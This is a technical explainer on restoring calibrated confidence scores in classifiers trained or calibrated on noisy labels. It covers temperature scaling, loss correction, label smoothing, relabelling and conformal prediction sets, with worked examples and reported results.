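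## What corrections restore and what they damage

Correcting distorted confidence scores requires information that the noisy training labels don't contain, such as the noise rates or a set of correct labels. Some methods rescale the scores of a trained network, while others change the loss or the labels during training. Restoring the right average confidence doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of the answers, and some corrections make the ranking worse.

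### Temperature scaling with clean and noisy labels

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network with a single number:

1. Set aside some labelled examples that the network has not trained on, called a calibration set.
2. Run the network on them and save the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by a temperature T, apply the softmax, and compute the cross-entropy against the labels. Try different values of T and keep the one with the lowest loss.
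4. From then on, divide the logits of every new input by this T.

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence scores, and one below 1 raises them. The predicted classes stay the same because the division doesn't change which logit is largest. Fitting the temperature doesn't require the noise rate, but it assumes that the calibration labels are correct.

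Suppose two networks for a ten-class task are both right 95% of the time. For simplicity, each gives all its answers the same score and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. The table shows what happens to their scores, with symmetric noise wherever labels are wrong:

| Training labels | Score before | Score after, clean calibration labels | Score after, 20% of calibration labels wrong |
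|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.95 (T = 1.10) | 0.76 (T = 1.69) |
| 20% wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 (T = 0.70) | 0.76 (T = 1.07) |

Temperature scaling with clean calibration labels reverses the fall in confidence without an estimate of the noise rate. If the calibration labels are noisy, it moves both networks' confidence to 0.76, the accuracy that a 95% accurate network appears to have on those labels. Both networks are then under-confident, including the one trained on clean labels.

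Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it doesn't need many clean labels. If specialists re-read 500 scans, they can measure an accuracy of about 95% to within two points. But a single temperature leaves the ranking of the answers almost unchanged, so it can't repair a ranking that label noise has damaged.

### One temperature per class

Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each predicted class for their network with noise in half of the CIFAR-100 classes. They used predicted classes for this *class-wise temperature scaling* because the true class of a new input is unknown.

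They also tried *vector scaling*, which multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant. The table shows their results, in per cent, when the calibration labels were clean. In both datasets, each label in half of the classes had a 30% chance of being redrawn. "Worst class" is the highest ECE for any predicted class.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Worst class | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Worst class |
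|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 | 87.0 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| One temperature | 71.5 | 3.6 | 32.7 | 87.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 |
| Class-wise temperatures | 71.5 | 3.2 | 23.7 | 87.0 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Vector scaling | 72.8 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 87.3 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the methods differ little in overall ECE, but the class-wise temperatures lower the worst class's ECE by 13 points. Overall ECE can even be lower for the method that calibrates each class worse. Zhao and colleagues give an example of two equally large classes in the same confidence bin, with accuracies of 0.52 and 0.48. A single temperature gives them confidences of 0.60 and 0.40, which are 8 points too high and 8 points too low, so the errors cancel and the bin's measured error is zero. Class-wise temperatures give 0.54 and 0.50, each only 2 points too high, and the bin's measured error is 2 points.

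Vector scaling can change which class the network predicts, while class-wise temperatures never do. On CIFAR-100, vector scaling raised overall accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered it in the noisy classes, which were already less accurate.

Class-specific temperatures can change the order of answers from different classes. In a two-class task, suppose a "cat" answer scores 0.70 and a "dog" answer scores 0.75. Temperatures of 0.7 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog" turn these scores into 0.77 and 0.71. If wrong labels had lowered only the "cat" scores, this restores the order that the noise had reversed. But each temperature depends on few examples, only about 50 per class for CIFAR-100, so some changes in order may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the ranking improved.

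### When the calibration labels are noisy too

If clean calibration labels are not available, the noise rate can partly replace them. Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger choose the temperature that minimises Noisy-adaECE, the calibration error after correcting each bin's accuracy for label noise. The table gives the adaECE on clean test labels, in per cent, for one network architecture trained on clean labels. Symmetric noise had changed 20% of the calibration labels.

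| Images | Before | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Noise-aware scaling, noisy labels | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

On all three datasets, ordinary scaling on noisy labels gave worse results than no scaling. When the noise rate was known, noise-aware scaling gave results close to those with clean labels.

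The results were less consistent when the training labels were noisy too and Penso had to estimate the transition matrix from them. With 20% noise, the skin-lesion network had an adaECE of 4.8% before any scaling, 4.4% after noise-aware scaling with the true matrix, and 6.5% with the estimated one, so scaling with the estimate was worse than not scaling at all. With 5% noise on the chest X-rays, over 60% of which belong to the "no finding" class, adaECE was 12.8% with the estimated matrix and 5.9% with ordinary scaling that ignored the noise. Penso attributes this to the unequal class sizes, for which there is no reliable way to estimate the matrix.

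Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, propose a method for two-class tabular data that requires neither clean labels nor a known noise rate. It uses isotonic regression to fit an increasing curve from old scores to new ones, but gives less weight to calibration examples to whose labels the model assigns a low probability. An example with a typical loss gets a weight of 0.5, and the weight falls towards a minimum of 0.05 as the loss rises.

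Suppose the median loss is 0.30 and the median distance from it is 0.15. If the model gives an example a 0.90 probability of being positive, a "positive" label gets a weight of 0.71 and a "negative" label gets 0.05. The weakness of this weighting is that an unlikely label may be correct. If 90% of such examples really are positive and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of them have a "positive" label. Ordinary isotonic regression would lower the score to about 0.74, while the weighted version would raise it to about 0.98. Weighting pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so it helps only to the extent that noise has pulled them towards the middle.

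Liu and colleagues tested it on nine small datasets, with noise in both the training and calibration labels. The table gives the average ECE of random forests on clean test labels, in per cent. This ECE compares the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positives, so it isn't based on the confidence score.

| Noise rate | Before | Isotonic regression | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
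| 10% | 15.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 19.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 21.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 18.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

At 40% noise, the weighted version made the scores worse. A more cautious variant therefore blends in the original scores when more than 29% of the calibration labels differ from the model's predictions. But if the model is poor, correct labels also differ from its predictions.

On average across all noise rates, the weighted version lowered ECE from 18.8% to 11.3% but also lowered AUC slightly, from 0.900 to 0.891. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, so 0.81 and 0.88 may both become 0.85. If the higher score belonged to a positive example and the lower to a negative one, a correct ordering becomes a tie. This AUC measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives, not how well its confidence scores separate right answers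 from wrong ones.

### Correcting the loss

If the transition matrix T is known, it can also be built into the training loss. *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. *Forward correction* converts the network's probabilities into the expected probabilities of the recorded labels before computing the loss. *Backward correction* replaces the loss with a sum of the losses for all possible labels, weighted by the inverse of T.

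Take a two-class task in which 20% of cats are labelled "dog" and the reverse. Let p be the network's probability for "cat".

With forward correction, the loss uses 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.6p + 0.2, as the probability of the label "cat". If 80% of a group of similar cat pictures have that label, the loss is lowest when 0.6p + 0.2 = 0.8, so p = 1. After training, the network outputs p itself, so the mislabelling no longer lowers its confidence.

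With backward correction, the loss for an image labelled "cat" is

1.33 × (loss for "cat") − 0.33 × (loss for "dog")

and the reverse for an image labelled "dog". Averaged over the 80% right and 20% wrong labels on cats, the two "dog" terms cancel and exactly one ordinary "cat" loss remains. On average, the network trains as if every label were correct.

The two corrections treat individual images very differently, as these losses for an image labelled "cat" show:

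| Probability of "cat" | Ordinary loss | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.14 | 1.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.52 | 0.23 |

Forward correction limits the penalty for contradicting a label to 1.61, so a wrong label has less influence. With backward correction, the loss has no lower limit and keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. Neither correction prevents memorisation, because for a single image both losses are lowest when the network is certain of the recorded label.

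Lukasik and colleagues found that both corrections made a network more confident in wrong labels as well as right ones. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels redrawn at random. Test ECE was 11.1% with ordinary training, but 16.5% with one correction and 26.6% with the other when both were set to match the noise. This suggests that the network was not under-confident before correction, but they don't report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Forward correction did improve accuracy, for example from 70.9% to 73.2% on ImageNet with 20% noise.

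Penso's medical results are more encouraging. The networks learned the matrix as an extra layer, a form of forward correction, and the layer was removed after training. With 20% noise, their adaECE before any scaling was 4.8% on skin lesions and 3.4% on colon tissue. If confidence had fallen as it does for an ideal learner, adaECE would have been about 16% to 18%.

Loss correction with the right matrix can also repair decisions and rankings that class-dependent noise has changed, but symmetric noise does not change an ideal learner's ranking in the first place.

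### Label smoothing and its opposite

On average, label smoothing gives the same training targets as extra symmetric noise. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the recorded label and 0.01 for each of the others. If an experimenter has redrawn 20% of the labels at random, an ideal learner's score for an unmistakable image is 0.82, and smoothing lowers it to about 0.75.

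Label smoothing can still help a real network, because it limits how much the network can lower its loss by memorising single labels. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the network can always lower the loss on an image by raising the logit of the recorded label. With the smoothed target above, the loss is lowest when that logit exceeds the others by 4.5, and it increases if the gap grows further. Lukasik and colleagues show that for linear models, smoothing acts like a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

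They measured the effect on the mislabelled training images of CIFAR-100, again with 20% of labels redrawn:

| Smoothing rate | Network predicts the true label | Network predicts the wrong recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 53.0% | 8.3% |

The network's confidence in the wrong labels also dropped. Smoothing did little to improve calibration, with an expected calibration error of 10.8% at a rate of 0.1 and 15.6% at 0.2. Lukasik and colleagues did not test whether, when labels are noisy, less memorisation makes up for the damage smoothing can do to the ranking.

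The smoothing rate can also be negative. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a three-class label that becomes 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1 at a rate of −0.3. These values are no longer probabilities, but the loss can still be computed. It falls when the network gives the recorded label a higher probability and falls further when the network gives the other labels lower ones, so confidence rises.

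With two classes and symmetric noise at rate e, they derive the best smoothing rate as

r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

where r* is the best rate for clean labels. Label noise already smooths the labels on average, so less deliberate smoothing is needed. If r* is 0.2, the best rate is 0.11 at 5% noise, 0 at 10% noise, and −0.33 at 20% noise. If r* is 0, the best rate at 20% noise is −0.67, which turns a two-class label into 1.33 and −0.33. Those are the weights of backward correction, so under symmetric noise the two methods are the same.

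Their accuracy results mostly fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the best positive and best negative smoothing rates both gave 88.9% accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, accuracy was 38.1% without smoothing, 41.6% with the best positive rate and 46.5% with the best negative rate. Negative smoothing sometimes needed a period of ordinary training first.

Wei and colleagues also plotted histograms of "model confidence" for right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10 test images, after training with 20% symmetric noise. They measured confidence as the probability of the *true* class minus the average probability of the others. As they lowered the smoothing rate from 0.4 to −0.8, the values for right answers moved towards the maximum and those for wrong answers towards the minimum. This may not mean that confidence separates right from wrong answers better on new images, because nobody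 can compute this measure without knowing the true class.

Suppose a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, giving 0.50 to "dog", 0.40 to "cat" and 0.10 to the other eight classes together. The measure is 0.33. If the network gives 1.00 to "dog", the measure falls to its minimum of −0.11, while the ordinary confidence score doubles. The histograms are therefore consistent with a network that has become more confident in both its mistakes and its correct answers.

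### New labels from a small reference set

Another approach is to replace the doubtful labels. Many methods change a wrong label to a single other class, even when the image is ambiguous. *TrainRef* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) instead replaces the label with probabilities for several classes.

One correction method starts from a small set of trusted examples, as few as one per class, and uses them to select training examples that are probably labelled correctly. It then alternates between improving the network and improving the dataset, assigning new labels by a vote among examples that are similar in the network's feature space. A blurred photograph might be labelled 60% "raven" and 40% "crow". *TrainRef* (2025), the project page for an earlier version, also lists training images that the method identified as belonging to none of the classes.

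Outside examples can help distinguish annotators' errors from real ambiguity, which is impossible from the noisy labels alone. Ma and colleagues report better results than several noise-handling and calibration methods on CIFAR-100 and two sets of real noisy images. In their user study, the network's confidence agreed well with people's intuition. The method's weak point is the feature space. One trusted raven shows little of how varied ravens are, so if the network places some ravens among the crows, the vote will give them the wrong labels.

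### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods worsen separation. This can happen because calibration depends on how the average score of a group of answers compares with its accuracy, whereas separation depends on which answers are in which group.

Here are 100 answers from a network, 90 of them right, before and after a change in training that lowers its scores:

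| | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 at 0.99, 10 at 0.95 | 2 at 0.99, 8 at 0.95 | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| After | 60 at 0.95, 30 at 0.80 | 3 at 0.95, 7 at 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.68 |

Before the change, the network is far too confident, but a physician who checks its 18 least certain answers finds eight of the ten mistakes. Afterwards, the scores are almost perfectly calibrated. About 95% of the answers scored 0.95 are right, as are 81% of those scored 0.80. But the physician has to check 37 answers to find seven mistakes, because the change has given many right answers low scores.

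A method that discourages high confidence on every training example can reduce AUROC, because it also lowers the scores of easy examples. Rescaling with a single temperature is much safer. Anyone who changes the training to improve calibration should measure AUROC before and after.

### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer with a score, a classifier can return a set of possible answers. *Conformal prediction* chooses the sets so that they contain the true class at least, say, 90% of the time. One simple version works like this:

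1. For each example in a calibration set, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the example's label.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these values do not exceed.
3. For a new input, return every class whose value is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are not calibrated, provided the calibration examples come from the same source as the new inputs. It holds on average over all inputs, so the sets may miss the true class more often for some kinds of image.

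With noisy calibration labels, the coverage guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and the prediction sets are usually too large. Suppose the experimenter redraws 20% of the labels at random. Even if the sets contained every true class, they would have to include half of the random labels to reach 90% coverage of the recorded labels, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This requires sets that contain about half of all the classes.

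Penso's results agree closely. The table gives the average number of classes in a set, using networks that others had already trained:

| Dataset | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Corrected | Corrected, with safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 3.6 | 501 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(An average below 1 means that some sets are empty.) The correction estimates how often the sets would contain the true class:

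(share of recorded labels in the sets − 0.2 × average share of all classes in the sets) / 0.8

If the sets at a given threshold contain a tenth of the classes and include 74% of the recorded labels, the estimate is (0.74 − 0.02)/0.8 = 0.90, which meets the target. The safety margin allows for chance variation in the calibration set. It raises the target by 1.9 percentage points for ImageNet with 25,000 calibration images. Margins from two earlier methods grow with the number of classes, and for ImageNet they are so large that every set must contain all 1,000 classes. With a general transition matrix, the correction still worked well in tests, but Penso's margin also becomes too large to be useful.

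How much label noise enlarges the sets depends on the noise rate and on which labels are wrong. If the experimenter randomly redraws only 5% of the labels, sets with a 90% target can miss almost all of the random labels. To reach the target, they then need to contain the true class about 95% of the time instead of 90%, which usually makes them only a little larger.

Human labelling errors also do less harm than random ones. In three versions of CIFAR-10N, 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong, but uncorrected prediction sets contained only 1.7 to 2.4 classes on average. People tend to confuse classes that look alike, so the wrong label is often the class the network ranks second, and a small set includes it. Correcting as if the errors were random shrank the sets to between 1.5 and 2.1 classes. In a fourth version, with about 9% wrong labels, one type of corrected set had a reported hit rate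 of 88.5%, below the target of 90%.

Penso proves that, for a 90% target and randomly redrawn labels, ignoring the noise gives a threshold at least as high as the corrected one, unless the resulting sets contain more than 90% of all classes on average. The sets therefore still include the true class often enough, but they can be larger than necessary and so less useful. If the errors are not random, the sets can also be too small. Suppose annotators label one kind of memo "letter", and a network learns to do the same. The calibration labels then match the network's predictions, the threshold stays low, and the set for such a memo may contain only "letter".

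### Using calibrated scores to find wrong labels

Calibration can also help to clean the training data. *Calibration Improves Detection of Mislabeled Examples* reported in November 2025 that calibrating a model makes it better at identifying wrong labels. This may be because detection often compares self-confidence, the probability the model gives to the recorded label, across classes. If a network gives correct "raven" labels an average of 0.60 and correct "flamingo" labels 0.95, a search for low self-confidence will flag too many ravens. Calibrating each class separately can reduce that difference. With two classes, rescaling with a single temperature does not change how labels rank by self-confidence, but it can still help if the search flags every label below a fixed probability.
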